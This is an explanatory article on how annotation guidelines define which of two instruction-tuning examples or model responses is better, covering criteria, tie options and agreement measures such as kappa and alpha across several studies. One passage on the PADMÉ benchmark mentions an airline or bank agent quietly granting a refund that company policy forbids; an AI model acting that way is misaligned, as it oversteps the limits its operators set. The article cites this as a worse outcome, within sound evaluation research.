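# How people judge which of two instruction-tuning examples is better: criteria, leniency and subjectivity in annotation guidelines

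## What annotators compare, and how their agreement is measured

Instruction tuning trains a general language model to follow requests. Developers first train the model to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. This gives it broad knowledge but little tendency to do what people ask, so they then train it on a smaller collection of requests paired with suitable answers. People called annotators have a large say in what goes into that collection and what happens to the model afterwards. They compare two examples, or two answers to the same request, and record which is better, following written rules called the annotation guideline.

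Each training example, called an instance, has an instruction, an output and sometimes a separate input. In an example from *DONKII* (Weber-Genzel, Litschko and colleagues, 2023), the instruction is "solve the following equation for x", the input is "x + 2 = 5", and the output would be "x = 3". The input is optional because the equation could be included in the instruction instead.

Training treats these parts differently. As Qin, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Unleashing the Power of Data Tsunami*, set out, the model reads the instruction and input but learns only to reproduce the output. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For an instance of n tokens whose output begins at token t, training reduces the quantity

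$$L = -\sum_{j=t}^{n} \log P(x_j \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{j-1})$$

P is the probability the model gave each output token, given everything before it. A token with probability 0.5 adds about 0.7 to the sum, and a token with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6. The formula doesn't depend on whether the output is true. If someone had typed "x = 7" into the output field, training would push the model towards 7 just as strongly.

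Alpaca, a collection of 52,000 instances that researchers generated with an OpenAI model in 2023, contains an instance that wrongly gives the mean of 3, 4, 6, 10 and 11 as 6.4 (it is 6.8). Having more instances doesn't obviously make up for such errors. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained one model on 1,000 carefully chosen instances and another of the same size on all of Alpaca. People who compared the two models' responses tended to prefer the first model's. This suggests that choosing instances carefully is worthwhile, but the two collections also differed in style and variety, so the experiment can't show that errors made the difference.

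### Three tasks that look alike

Weber-Genzel and colleagues compared pairs of whole instances to decide which one belongs in a training set. They took 300 Alpaca instances that were missing from a volunteer-corrected version of the dataset and paired each with the most similar instance in that version, as ranked by a standard text-search score. Three of the researchers then judged whether one member of each pair was clearly preferable because the other contained an error. The two instructions could differ and were sometimes unrelated. One example in the paper pairs a question about deserts in the Sahara with a request to identify a bird from a picture. The desert instance is preferable because the model can't process images.

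These labels are meant for cleaning data. When all three researchers agreed on which instance was better, they added the worse one to a set of known errors, then used that set to test programs that rank instances by how likely they are to be faulty. With a good enough program, someone cleaning a large dataset can inspect only the top of the ranking.

Choosing the better of two responses to the same instruction is a different task from choosing between two instances, each with its own instruction. The two responses form a response pair, and the recorded judgement (A is better, B is better, or neither) is a preference label. Flaws in the instruction matter less when comparing responses because both answer the same one, whereas a muddled instruction can be the reason an annotator rejects an instance.

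One of the two main uses of preference labels is to compare models. Zhou and colleagues gave 300 test prompts to their own model and five others, then asked crowd workers which response was better, or whether neither was significantly better. The workers judged their model's response at least as good as that of the April 2023 version of GPT-4 in 43% of cases.

The other use is training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers start with an instruction-tuned model, have it produce several responses to each prompt, and ask people to compare them. They use the preference labels to train a reward model, which scores responses. Then they adjust the language model to produce higher-scoring responses. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that they also keep it from drifting too far from the starting model. Some newer methods leave out the reward model and train on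 the preference labels directly. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) treats these methods alongside RLHF because they rely on the same human judgements. Annotators sometimes rank more than two responses at once, which yields a label for every pair, so ranking four responses gives six labels.

The remaining task is to rate one response by itself. Zhou and colleagues rated 50 of their model's responses this way, as failures, passes or excellent answers. Half were excellent and six failed. A preference label doesn't show whether either response is good, because annotators can prefer A to B when both are excellent or both are useless. It also doesn't show how much better A is, unless annotators record that separately.

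Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, collected both comparisons and ratings of single responses, and the two methods ranked a pair of models in opposite orders. GPT-4 compared various models' responses with those of the same rival. A small model trained partly on text from other AI models won 48.6% of its comparisons, while a model about nine times its size, trained only on human-authored datasets, won 43.4%. When human raters marked single responses as acceptable or not, the larger model did better. The reversal can't be attributed to the task alone, because the judge also changed.

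Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had the same people judge responses in two ways. Their 33 annotators, recruited through a graduate computer science course, worked on 720 response pairs. Each person rated every response in their share from 1 to 5, and at another time chose between the two responses in each pair, with "none" allowed. The researchers then converted each person's ratings into a preference, counting equal ratings as no preference, and compared it with that person's direct choice.

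The two methods matched in 60% of cases. In another 28% one method gave a preference and the other gave none, and in the remaining 12% the person favoured a different response under each method. Dsouza and Kovatchev suggest that the two tasks may be measuring different things. That could be right, but people also contradict themselves when they repeat the same task, and without a repeat as a baseline it is hard to say how much of the mismatch is ordinary inconsistency. Either way, it seems unsafe to substitute a pair of ratings for a preference label.

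### Better for what?

Annotators need to know what kind of model the examples are meant to train before they can do any of these tasks. For example, an instruction might ask the model to rewrite a Wikipedia article but give only a web address as the input. This is a good training example for a model that can open web pages, but it teaches a model that can't to make things up. Weber-Genzel and colleagues therefore told annotators to assume a text-only model without tools, "like GPT3 or Llama". That was a sensible assumption in 2023, but many current models browse the web and read images, and for them the same pair could deserve a different label.

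Which of two responses is better also depends on what "better" means. If a user asks how to pick a lock, the fuller answer is better if "better" means more helpful, but a refusal may be better if it means less likely to cause harm. Wang and colleagues asked their raters which response was more helpful. Dsouza and Kovatchev asked about "quality" and deliberately left the word undefined to see how personal interpretations varied. That is a reasonable way to study annotators, but it would work poorly for cleaning a dataset, because the person deleting instances needs to know what the label meant.

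Researchers who select training data use "good" in several senses. Qin and colleagues distinguish quality (a clear instruction with a correct and relevant response), diversity (how much ground the whole collection covers) and importance (how much an instance would improve a particular model), and note that earlier work often used the three words interchangeably. An instance can do well on one criterion and badly on another. For example, the thousandth correct addition problem in a collection has quality but adds almost no diversity. Annotators who aren't told which sense applies may choose different ones.

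Few published guidelines are as detailed as DONKII's, which is useful partly because anyone can read it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists highly detailed instructions among the things needed to get good human data, and reports that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with both fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

The annotators first labelled each sample alone and then settled their differences in discussion, because even experts had missed crucial details and revised their labels once they talked. Weber-Genzel and colleagues acknowledge that this prevented them from reliably estimating how far the annotators agreed, since such an estimate requires labels that people chose independently.

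### Three ways to score the same ten pairs

Here are invented labels from two annotators who judged ten response pairs without consulting each other.

| Pair | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | A | A | B | A | A | tie | B | tie | A | B |
| Annotator 2 | A | A | B | tie | B | tie | B | A | A | tie |
| Same label | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
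| Tie-discounted points | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ | 0 | 1 | 1 | ½ | 1 | ½ |

Percentage agreement is the number of pairs with the same label divided by the number of pairs. Here it is 6/10, or 60%.

That figure counts all four disagreements equally, although the annotators chose opposite responses only on pair 5. Zhou and colleagues used a more lenient score, tie-discounted agreement, which gives one point for the same label, half a point when exactly one of the two annotators chose a tie, and nothing otherwise. The ten pairs earn 7.5 points, or 75%. Dsouza and Kovatchev report a "soft" agreement that is more lenient still, because it gives full credit whenever either annotator had no preference. It would score these ten pairs at 90%. Readers therefore need to know the scoring rule to interpret an agreement percentage.

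All of these scores also include some agreement that comes from luck. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (2008), give two reasons why the amount of chance agreement varies between studies. The first is the number of possible labels. People who guess evenly between two labels will match half the time, but with three labels they will match only a third of the time. The second is how evenly the labels are used. If two annotators choosing between two labels each use the first one for 95% of items, they would agree by chance on 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5% of items, so an observed agreement of 90% would be slightly worse than chance.

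Kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, takes the luck out:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

The denominator is the room for improvement over chance, and the numerator is how much of that room the annotators used. To estimate chance agreement, kappa imagines that each annotator keeps their own mix of labels but hands them out at random. Annotator 1 chose A five times, B three times and a tie twice. Annotator 2 chose A four times, B three times and a tie three times. The chance that both say A is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. For B it is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and for a tie it is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.35, so

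$$\kappa = \frac{0.60 - 0.35}{1 - 0.35} \approx 0.38$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means the annotators agreed less often than they would by chance. Tie-discounted agreement does not correct for chance. Random labelling with the same proportions of each label would score about 54% on it, which makes the 75% less impressive.

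Weighted kappa lets some disagreements count for less than others. If a tie against a preference counts as half a disagreement, the ten pairs score 0.46. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, and it works with any number of annotators, missing labels and weights. Artstein and Poesio's derivation shows that unweighted alpha is not quite the same as Cohen's kappa for two annotators with no missing labels, although *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) equates them. Alpha pools the annotators' labels to estimate chance agreement, while kappa keeps each annotator's label distribution separate. Alpha also makes a small correction for sample size, and for the ten pairs it is 0.41.

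James points out that the thresholds researchers often use to label kappa values "fair" or "moderate" have never been generally accepted. Sample size deserves at least as much attention, because a single choice can change kappa considerably when there are few pairs. If annotator 2 had chosen A on pair 5, kappa would have been 0.52 instead of 0.38. A confidence interval, the range in which the true value plausibly lies, shows this uncertainty, and James considers it essential to report one.

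### Reliability and validity

Agreement is evidence of reliability, meaning that the same item would get the same label again, but it doesn't establish validity, meaning that the label measures what it was meant to measure. Artstein (2012), in *Agreement as a window to the process of corpus annotation*, illustrates reliability by comparing a mercury thermometer, whose readings vary by 0.1°C, with a less reliable infrared one, whose readings vary by 0.4°C. The mercury thermometer would still be more reliable if its scale were printed three degrees too high, even though every reading would be wrong.

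Annotators can agree closely even when a guideline has them judge the wrong thing. If they were told to choose whichever response has more words, they would agree almost perfectly, but their agreement wouldn't show that the longer response was better. GPT-4 may have had a milder version of this problem as a judge in 2023. Zhou and colleagues found that it almost always agreed with itself. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between a model's win rate under GPT-4 and the number of unique tokens in its responses. They did not think GPT-4 was merely counting tokens, and richer answers may often be better. But GPT-4's consistency doesn't show whether it was rewarding substance or length.

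Artstein and Poesio argue that validity requires agreement, because if annotators are inconsistent, either some of them are wrong or the scheme doesn't suit the data. James is more accepting of disagreement, which may reflect real ambiguity in the item. Whether validity requires agreement seems to depend on whether the pair has a right answer. Two annotators who disagree about whether 6.4 is the mean of five numbers can't both be right. But if they disagree about which of two poems is more moving, both labels may accurately report their preferences, though neither establishes a fact about the poems.

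When annotators choose between two instances, the one they prefer is supposed to make a better model. One instance among 52,000 affects the model too little to measure, so researchers can only test such labels in bulk, by training one model on the cleaned collection and another on the original and comparing the two.

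## The answer options and criteria that guidelines set

Weber-Genzel and colleagues found their 300 suspect Alpaca instances using AlpacaDataCleaned, a volunteer project that had been correcting the dataset by hand and with automatic rules. If an instance was missing from the cleaned version, someone had presumably changed or removed it.

The researchers found the closest match for each suspect with BM25, a search-engine formula that scores texts by the words they share and gives rare words more weight. If a volunteer had repaired the suspect, the closest match would often be the repaired copy, but if a volunteer had deleted it, the search would return something else with similar words. This may be why the question about deserts was paired with the request to identify a bird, since the desert answer mentions the "Great Western Erg" and the bird is a "Western Great Egret".

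The annotators didn't know which example in each pair came from the cleaned version. Someone who knew might assume the corrected copy was better, but volunteers' corrections can make an instance worse. For each pair, the annotators chose one of four labels: A is better than B, B is better than A, A and B are the same, or "I don't know". They could also leave a short comment explaining why.

When all three annotators agreed on a preference after their discussion, the better instance went into a clean set and the worse one into a set of known errors. All other instances went into a pool of unknown quality, whether everyone considered the pair equal, nobody could judge it or the annotators never agreed on it. The finished dataset therefore doesn't keep the label sheet's distinction between "the same" and "I don't know".

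This produced 146 known errors and 173 clean instances. The counts should match, since the procedure adds one of each per pair, but both suggest that roughly half of the 300 pairs ended in a unanimous preference. Of the errors, 77 are noise, meaning technical debris such as a placeholder left in an empty field. Another 29 require something a text-only model can't handle, such as an image or a web page. Only 14 are errors of fact or arithmetic, 13 are outputs that are wrong in some other way, and 13 are instances that omit information the model needs.

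This mix affects what the labels can be used to test. The error-finding program that did best overall ranked instances by the average probability that a model gave to the output tokens. On noise, its average precision, which measures how well a ranking places errors near the top, was 49.8%, compared with 48.4% for a random order. It may have done little better than random because a stray placeholder in the input barely changes how predictable the output is.

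Annotators made only relative judgements. If both instances were terrible but B was clearly worse, they were to choose A. This probably makes individual choices easier, but it is an unreliable way to build a clean set. If two instances both contain wrong arithmetic and one also contains a placeholder, annotators should prefer the one without the placeholder, which then goes into the clean set with its wrong answer. Weber-Genzel and colleagues describe that set as containing no errors in one place and few to none in another, and the second description is safer.

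The threshold was stricter for Super-NaturalInstructions, a collection of tasks that each have one instruction and many inputs and outputs. Annotators compared each task before and after its final review. As a rule of thumb, they were to call the two versions equal unless more than 90% of the changed instances contained an error. Only 17 of the 455 tasks with at least one changed output passed this threshold. Versions labeled equal could still differ in quality, since a task with errors in half of its changed instances would count as equal to its corrected version.

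### What counts as a difference

The guideline for the Alpaca pairs has eleven rules. Each describes one difference between A and B, assuming all else is equal. The rules cover unclear instructions, formatting, qualities of the whole dataset, personal taste, doubt, factual correctness, noise, judging only the output, tools, images and facts that change over time.

Under the rule on factual correctness, A is better if its output can be interpreted as correct and B's can't. The example instruction asks for the most popular song released in 2020 so far. Output A is "Blinding Lights" by The Weeknd and output B is "The Box" by Roddy Ricch. The guidelines accept A because popularity can be measured in several ways, but reject B because "The Box" came out in 2019. "Blinding Lights" also came out in 2019, in late November, so by the same test both answers are wrong and the pair should be rated equal.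 If experts can miss this in an example they chose themselves, annotators will probably make similar mistakes unless they look up each claim.

The example for noise is a request to suggest the best strategy for a five-second TV commercial. The input field is empty in A and contains "NoInput" in B. A is better because "NoInput" is a technical leftover that no user would have typed.

The output-only rule tells annotators to ignore the quality of the instruction and input. In the example, instance A has the instruction "Convert the following number in hexadecimal format" and the input "18", while B puts the number in the instruction. The two count as equal, even if an annotator prefers A's tidier layout. Weber-Genzel and colleagues justify the rule by saying that nobody knows whether a poor input with a good output helps or harms training. This seems fair, because training rewards the model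 only for reproducing the output, and real users write clumsy requests, so a good answer to one might be a useful example.

Under the tool rule, an instance is worse if the model would need a search engine or browser to answer it. In the example, a request to rewrite a Wikipedia article from its web address is worse than a request for an overview of the same topic, volcanology. Under the image rule, an instance is worse if it needs a picture. In the example, both instances are requests for a critique of a painting, but B is worse because it has only the note "[Painting attached]", while A describes the painting in words.

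Finally, an instance is worse if its answer will change over time. "What is the name of the 46th president of the United States?" is better than the same question about the current president. Joe Biden was the answer to both in 2023, but since January 2025 he has been the answer only to the first. The stated aim is for the model to handle such knowledge gracefully. It isn't obvious that the rule serves this aim, because removing every question about the present doesn't teach the model how to answer one. An output that gave a name and the date to which it applied might teach this better, but under the rule, how well the output handles the question makes no difference.

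### Where the rules conflict

If annotators followed the output-only rule literally, several of the other rules would have no effect. In the examples for noise, unclear instructions, tools, images and changing facts, the difference is in the instruction or the input, so annotators who judged only the output would have no reason to prefer A.

Perhaps the output-only rule is meant to cover wording and layout, with exceptions for instructions and inputs that make a good answer impossible. This would explain the missing painting and the web address, but not "NoInput", because a model can suggest a strategy for a commercial even with that word in the input field. The pair is therefore equal under the output-only rule but unequal under the noise rule. This conflict could matter a lot, since noise makes up more than half of the known errors. How much is hard to say, because the category also includes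 noise in the output, such as a repeated instruction.

The rules also assume that everything else is equal, which can't be true of the desert and the bird, because they differ in topic, in answer and in whether the model needs a picture. Even closely matched pairs can differ in two ways at once. Suppose A gives the correct mean of five numbers but has "NoInput" in its input field, while B has a clean input and the wrong mean. The noise rule favours B, but A is better on factual correctness. Most people would probably choose A, since training on B teaches a wrong answer. But the guideline doesn't rank the rules, and when more than one applies it leaves the choice to the annotator's best judgement.

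Three colleagues can settle such cases sensibly by discussing them, but their reasons don't become part of the written guideline, so another team could follow that guideline and settle the cases differently. Weber-Genzel and colleagues report that even their annotators, who had similar backgrounds, sometimes disagreed substantially about what counts as an error.

### Rules that depended on the model

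A fifth of the errors (29) involve images, web pages and the like, and they count as errors because the model is assumed to be text-only and to have no tools. They may not be errors for models that can browse the web and read images.

Most of them probably do. The input "[Painting attached]" contains no painting, so no model can critique it. Web addresses are less clear-cut. Alpaca contains a request to summarise a New York Times article, with an address as the input and a confident summary as the output, but the model that wrote the summary could not open the page. A model that can browse should learn to open the page before summarising it, and this example would teach it to skip that step.

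The rules give the wrong result when B contains a real image, or a full record of a model opening a page and using what it found. In 2023 an annotator would have had to mark B as worse, even though B could easily be more valuable for a model with those abilities.

### Ranking helpfulness, truth and harm

A similar problem arises in guidelines for comparing responses when one response is more useful and the other is more accurate. OpenAI gave its annotators an explicit order of priorities for InstructGPT, an early model trained on preference labels. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that OpenAI hired about 40 contractors. They first scored each response from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it made anything up. They then ranked the four to nine responses to each prompt, and were encouraged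 to use ties when two were of similar quality.

The instructions for the final evaluation of the models defined three criteria. A helpful response follows the user's intention and helps to solve the task. A truthful one contains accurate information and doesn't mislead. A harmless one doesn't injure people physically, psychologically or socially, or damage property, institutions or the environment. For most tasks, truthfulness and harmlessness mattered more than helpfulness. Annotators could rank the more helpful response higher only if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes matter such as medicine, law or loan applications.

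Suppose someone asks how to fix a dripping tap. One response explains the repair well but gets the year of a plumbing standard wrong, and the other contains no mistakes but only suggests calling a plumber. Annotators should prefer the first because it meets all three conditions. If the question were about the dose of a medicine, the exception wouldn't apply, and they should prefer the response without mistakes, even if it were much less useful.

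When two responses were similarly helpful but untruthful or harmful in different ways, annotators had to choose the one less likely to harm the user, or record a tie if they couldn't tell. In borderline cases, they were to ask themselves which response they would rather receive from a customer assistant.

When the contractors labelled the training data, they instead ranked helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness. A useful but partly false response could therefore win a comparison in training and lose the same comparison in the final test. Anyone who reuses preference labels needs to know which version of the instructions the annotators had, because the same label can reflect different priorities.

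OpenAI also stopped asking contractors whether each response was potentially harmful, as it had early in the project, because answering required too much speculation about how someone might use the response. The researchers replaced this criterion with narrower questions, such as whether the response contained violent content or was inappropriate for a customer assistant. These are easier to answer from the text alone, but they will miss harms that nobody thought to list.

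Annotators can find a guideline clear and still choose different responses. Ouyang and colleagues surveyed their contractors, and all 19 who replied agreed that the instructions had made their task clear. Yet the contractors who labelled the training data agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time. Screening annotators may not help much either. These contractors had passed a test that included agreement with the researchers' own rankings, but a separate group that hadn't taken it agreed with each other slightly more often, at 77.3%.

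*Comparison Labeling Instructions* (Lambert, 2023) is partly based on OpenAI's document but sets a much simpler task. Annotators chose the more helpful of two responses, meaning the one they personally found more useful, and did not rank truth or harm separately. They answered on a scale from 1 (A is much better) to 8 (B is much better). The scale had no midpoint, so annotators who thought the responses were tied had to choose 4, a slight preference for A, or 5, a slight preference for B. As a result, a 4 or 5 in the data can mean either a real slight preference or a tie.

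### Ordered rules and two kinds of tie

Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Which Prompts Make The Difference?*, ordered their criteria instead of writing exceptions. To find prompts that separate two models efficiently, they had people compare the models' responses. Annotators looked first at whether each response fulfilled the task, then at grammar, then at whether the text made sense. If the other criteria were met, personal preference could also count, under the heading of creativity.

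One of their prompts asks for a sentence that uses the words "kitchen", "sit" and "table". Response A is "A man sits at a table in a kitchen" and response B is "The kitchen sits at the table". Each is a single grammatical sentence that uses all three words, but only A makes sense, so A is better under the rule about sense.

The order gives odd results in other cases. Grammar comes before sense, so an annotator who followed the list strictly would prefer "The kitchen sits at the table" to "A man sit at a table in a kitchen". But annotators also had a general instruction to choose whichever response followed the guidelines most closely, which lets them weigh the rules together and choose the sensible sentence despite its small mistake. The guideline supports both answers, so annotators still need to use judgement.

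The guidelines also had to explain in detail what counted as fulfilling the task. For the sentence-writing prompts, all the words had to appear together in a single sentence, though the response could include other sentences. Annotators could accept "sat" for "sit" and "football" for "ball". When a response invented a scenario to explain an answer, they had to decide case by case. They could ask about difficult examples on a shared Slack channel. As with the DONKII discussions, part of the guideline must have ended up in conversations that other researchers can't consult.

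Boubdir and colleagues let annotators record a tie as either "Both good" or "Both bad". The distinction is useful because models that both answer badly need much more work than models that both answer well. The researchers still counted both options as ties when they compared the models, since neither option shows which model is better.

### Responses to different instructions

Most guidelines for response pairs assume that both responses answer the same instruction. In *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges*, Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues (2025) instead showed annotators two instructions, each with its own response, and asked them to choose the better combination or mark the two as equal. They call this a joint preference.

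Their illustration shows how the same list can be a good or bad response, depending on the instruction. If the instruction asks for four fruits other than apple, "Apple, Orange, Banana, Grape" is worse than a list without apples. But if the instruction simply asks for four fruits, the list is a better response than "wear sunscreen, don't litter" is to a request for beach activities.

Joint preference annotation looks similar to the task that Weber-Genzel and colleagues set, since both involve whole instances with different instructions. They differ in what annotators should hold against an instance. For a joint preference, annotators judge how well each response answers its own instruction. A muddled instruction isn't a fault in itself, and the instance can still win if the response handles it well. When the aim is to choose training data, a muddled instruction may be a reason to leave the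 instance out.

Joint preferences get more labels out of existing data. With one response for each of 1,000 instructions, there are no ordinary response pairs to label, but 499,500 possible joint pairs. Joint preferences can also separate two responses that both won their ordinary comparisons, which those comparisons alone can't do. Bansal and colleagues trained a model on joint preferences, and its win rate was 5.2 percentage points higher on summaries and 3.3 points higher on dialogue than a model trained in the standard way on ordinary response pairs.

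Joint comparisons seem to be harder for people than ordinary ones, at least for summaries. Two annotators agreed on 69% of ordinary summary pairs but only 62% of joint ones. For dialogue, agreement was 70.1% on ordinary pairs and 68.8% on joint ones. (The paper's text gives an average of 68% for joint pairs, but these figures average 65.4%.) Agreement probably drops more for summaries because the annotator has to read two different posts and decide which summary is more faithful to its own source.

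### One criterion at a time

Guidelines can also avoid weighing criteria against each other by asking about only one, as Chang, Mao and Qi (2026) did in *PADMÉ* when building a test for language models that grade AI agents. Their annotators compared two conversations in which an agent had tried to help a simulated customer of an airline, bank, shop or telecoms company. The agents could look things up and make changes to accounts, and the annotators could see each of these tool calls. Tool use was an ordinary part of what these annotators judged, whereas the need for tools would have counted against an instance under the 2023 rules for Alpaca.

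Each pair came with one criterion: friendliness, clarity of communication or whether the agent resolved the task. The definitions covered what to ignore as well as what to consider. Annotators judging friendliness were to consider the agent's manner and not whether it solved the problem, so a warm agent who failed could be rated above a rude one who succeeded. For task resolution, a correct refusal counted as a success. If the company's policy didn't allow a refund, an agent who explained this plainly had done better than one who quietly gave the refund anyway.

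Annotators had to choose one of the two conversations and record whether the choice was a guess, a leaning or a certainty. If they couldn't separate the two, they had to pick one and mark it as a guess. This keeps information that a scale without a midpoint loses, so researchers can later treat the guesses as ties or give them less weight. The certainty ratings also seem informative, since Krippendorff's alpha was 0.55 on the 41 pairs for which all three annotators were certain and 0.27 on the other 109.

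Asking annotators about a single criterion is easier than creating conversations that differ only in that criterion. Chang and colleagues created each pair by giving the agent different instructions about one criterion, for example to be clear in one conversation and confusing in the other. They then used an automatic check to score how well the agent had completed the task, from 0 to 1. In the pairs about clarity, the agent meant to be clearer scored 0.08 higher on average, whereas friendliness made no detectable difference. Most of the 316 clarity pairs had equal scores, but the agent meant to be clearer scored higher in 40 and lower in 14. In those 54 pairs, an annotator trying to judge clarity alone may find the difference in outcome hard to ignore.

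The table sets the agreement figures beside the designs that produced them.

| Guideline | What annotators compared | Ways to avoid a preference | Agreement between annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weber-Genzel and colleagues | Two whole instances | "The same" or "I don't know" | No estimate, because they discussed their labels |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Four to nine responses | Tie | 72.6% |
| Boubdir and colleagues | Two responses | "Both good" or "Both bad" | About 70% |
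| Bansal and colleagues | Two responses to one instruction, or to different ones | "Equal" | 69–70% for one instruction, 62–69% for different ones |
| Chang and colleagues | Two conversations, on one criterion | None, but a choice can be marked as a guess | 67.6% |

Ranking the guidelines by the last column would be a mistake, because the annotators had different material and different amounts of training, and the number of options changes how often people agree by chance. The 67.6% comes from a choice between two options and corresponds to an average kappa of 0.35, while the 70.1% that Bansal and colleagues report for ordinary dialogue pairs comes from a choice between three. If the 70.1% counts only identical labels, and annotators chose A and B equally often, kappa would be about 0.40 if nobody ever chose "equal" and about 0.55 if they chose it a third of the time. The difference of 2.5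 percentage points could therefore mean a difference in kappa of 0.05 to 0.20.

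## Ambiguous and underspecified instructions

An underspecified instruction leaves out something a reader needs in order to know which response the user wants. Weber-Genzel and colleagues consider instance B worse than instance A for this reason only if it is impossible to guess the user's intent from B's instruction but possible to guess it from A's.

In the guideline's example, both instances have the list [3, 7, 2, 5] as input. Instruction A is "Find the average value of the following list of numbers" and instruction B is "Process the following data and output the results". A is better because it has one right answer, 4.25. B could mean adding the numbers (17), sorting them (2, 3, 5, 7) or finding the largest (7), and nothing in the instance favours any of these. If B's output were 4.25, training on it would teach the model to treat a request to process data as a request for an average.

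Under another rule in the guideline, however, annotators should call two instances equal if both outputs can be interpreted as correct. Since 4.25 is a correct result of one kind of processing, an annotator who started from that rule could reasonably record a tie.

The rule also covers only unclear intent, not cases where the intent is clear but the material is missing. One Alpaca instance asks for a tweet summarising an article about an animal rescue in Thailand. The input field contains only "The article", yet the output is a tweet about a rescue that freed 63 bears. The user's intent is clear, so the rule as written gives no reason to reject the instance. Weber-Genzel and colleagues still counted it as an error, because a model should ask the user for the missing article instead of making one up.

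Invented details may make such instances easier to find. The best of the error-finding programs had an average precision of 72.2% on underspecified Alpaca instances, compared with 48.0% for a random order. That result comes from only 13 instances, but the program also did better than chance (68.0% against 50.0%) on 2,460 instances from another dataset whose prompts the researchers had deliberately cut short.

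If the model ought to ask, then an instance whose output asks for the missing article is a good training example, but the written rule makes no exception for it. For example, if the output for "Process the following data" were "What would you like me to do with these numbers?", annotators who followed the rule literally would still mark the instance as worse because its instruction is unclear, even though the output shows the behaviour that Weber-Genzel and colleagues want.

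### Four ways to treat an unclear prompt

*Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) gives "What is a transformer?" as an example of an ambiguous query. If response A accurately explains the electrical device and response B accurately explains the type of neural network, the label an annotator should record depends on how the guideline treats ambiguity.

If the guideline accepts any reasonable reading of an instruction, annotators label two good responses to different readings a tie. Weber-Genzel and colleagues treat the question about the most popular song of 2020 this way. The tie shows that each response is good on its own reading, but not which reading users are more likely to have in mind. In the neural network example, if nine in ten people who typed the question meant the network, a model trained on these labels could not learn that from them.

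A guideline can instead ask annotators to guess the intent. Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors that a helpful response answers the question the user meant to ask, even if the user mis-asked it. The label then depends on both a guess about the user's intent and a judgement of the response. An electrician and a programmer could agree on the quality of both explanations but record opposite labels if they guessed different intents, which would look like a disagreement about quality in the data.

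OpenAI's instructions were meant to limit guessing. The model shouldn't assume that "football" means American football, or assume facts that the user didn't give. For example, when writing a polite reply to an email, it shouldn't make up that the user can't come this time but is free next weekend. But it can make up a context for an email to Socrates, because that is part of the task.

Annotators can also reject an unclear prompt, using a skip button like the one in OpenAI's labelling interface or a label for incomprehensible prompts. The pair then gets no preference label, which keeps guesses out of the data. But if annotators skip most unclear prompts, the model will have had little training in how to respond to the ones people send after its release.

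The remaining option is to supply the missing context. Almost all annotators will choose A if they know that the user is studying electrical engineering, and B if they know that the user is a programmer. The label is then much easier to interpret, but it holds only for that user, and someone has to provide the context.

### What context did to human ratings

Malaviya and colleagues tested this last option. They first sampled 3,580 queries from five collections that researchers use to compare models, including 2,500 from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' responses. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then sorted the queries into types, and a query could belong to more than one.

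| Type of query | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | "Can you summarize recent work on mRNAs?" | 76.2% |
| Closed-ended | "What is the capital of France?" | 27.5% |
| Subjective | "Who is the greatest philosopher from the 20th century?" | 18.7% |
| Incomplete | "What is the best team in the league?" | 18.3% |
| Ambiguous | "What is a transformer?" | 1.9% |

How common underspecification is depends on which of these types count. Fewer than 1 query in 50 has two distinct meanings, and nearly a fifth lack essential information. Most queries are open-ended, so many responses would be acceptable. DONKII's rule would probably apply to few of these, since it is usually easy to guess what someone wants from, for example, a summary of recent research.

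The researchers represented context as follow-up questions with answers. A follow-up to "Is coffee good for you?" could be "Do you have hypertension?" with the answer "Yes". The researchers used three language models to label which queries needed context and to generate up to ten questions for each, with a set of possible answers to each question. All three models labelled 1,881 queries as needing context. The researchers took one model's questions for each query and kept those that all three models labelled as important.

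They then had people check the results for 154 queries. Most raters found about 76% of the questions important. They judged about 90% of the answer sets realistic, 80% diverse and 75% complete. GPT-4o chose one answer to each question so that the answers together described a consistent user.

The main experiment compared three pairs of models in three settings. In the first, neither the models nor the raters saw any context. In the second, the models answered without context but the raters saw it. In the third, both had it. Three people judged the responses to each of 100 queries for every pair of models in every setting, which gave 2,700 ratings. They could choose either response or a tie, and they explained their choice in writing.

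| Models compared | Measure | No context | Context for raters only | Context for models and raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5-Flash | Agreement | 70.7% | 75.0% | 76.0% |
| | Ties | 11.0% | 8.6% | 14.3% |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B | Agreement | 66.0% | 71.3% | 74.7% |
| | Ties | 3.8% | 17.7% | 20.0% |
| Gemma-2-27B and Jamba-1.5-Large | Agreement | 71.3% | 74.0% | 74.3% |
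| | Ties | 7.1% | 13.3% | 16.1% |

Agreement rose in all six comparisons with the first setting, but only the 8.7-point gain for Claude and Llama when both the models and the raters had context was statistically significant. The other five gains, of 2.7 to 5.3 points, could be chance, although their consistent direction is encouraging.

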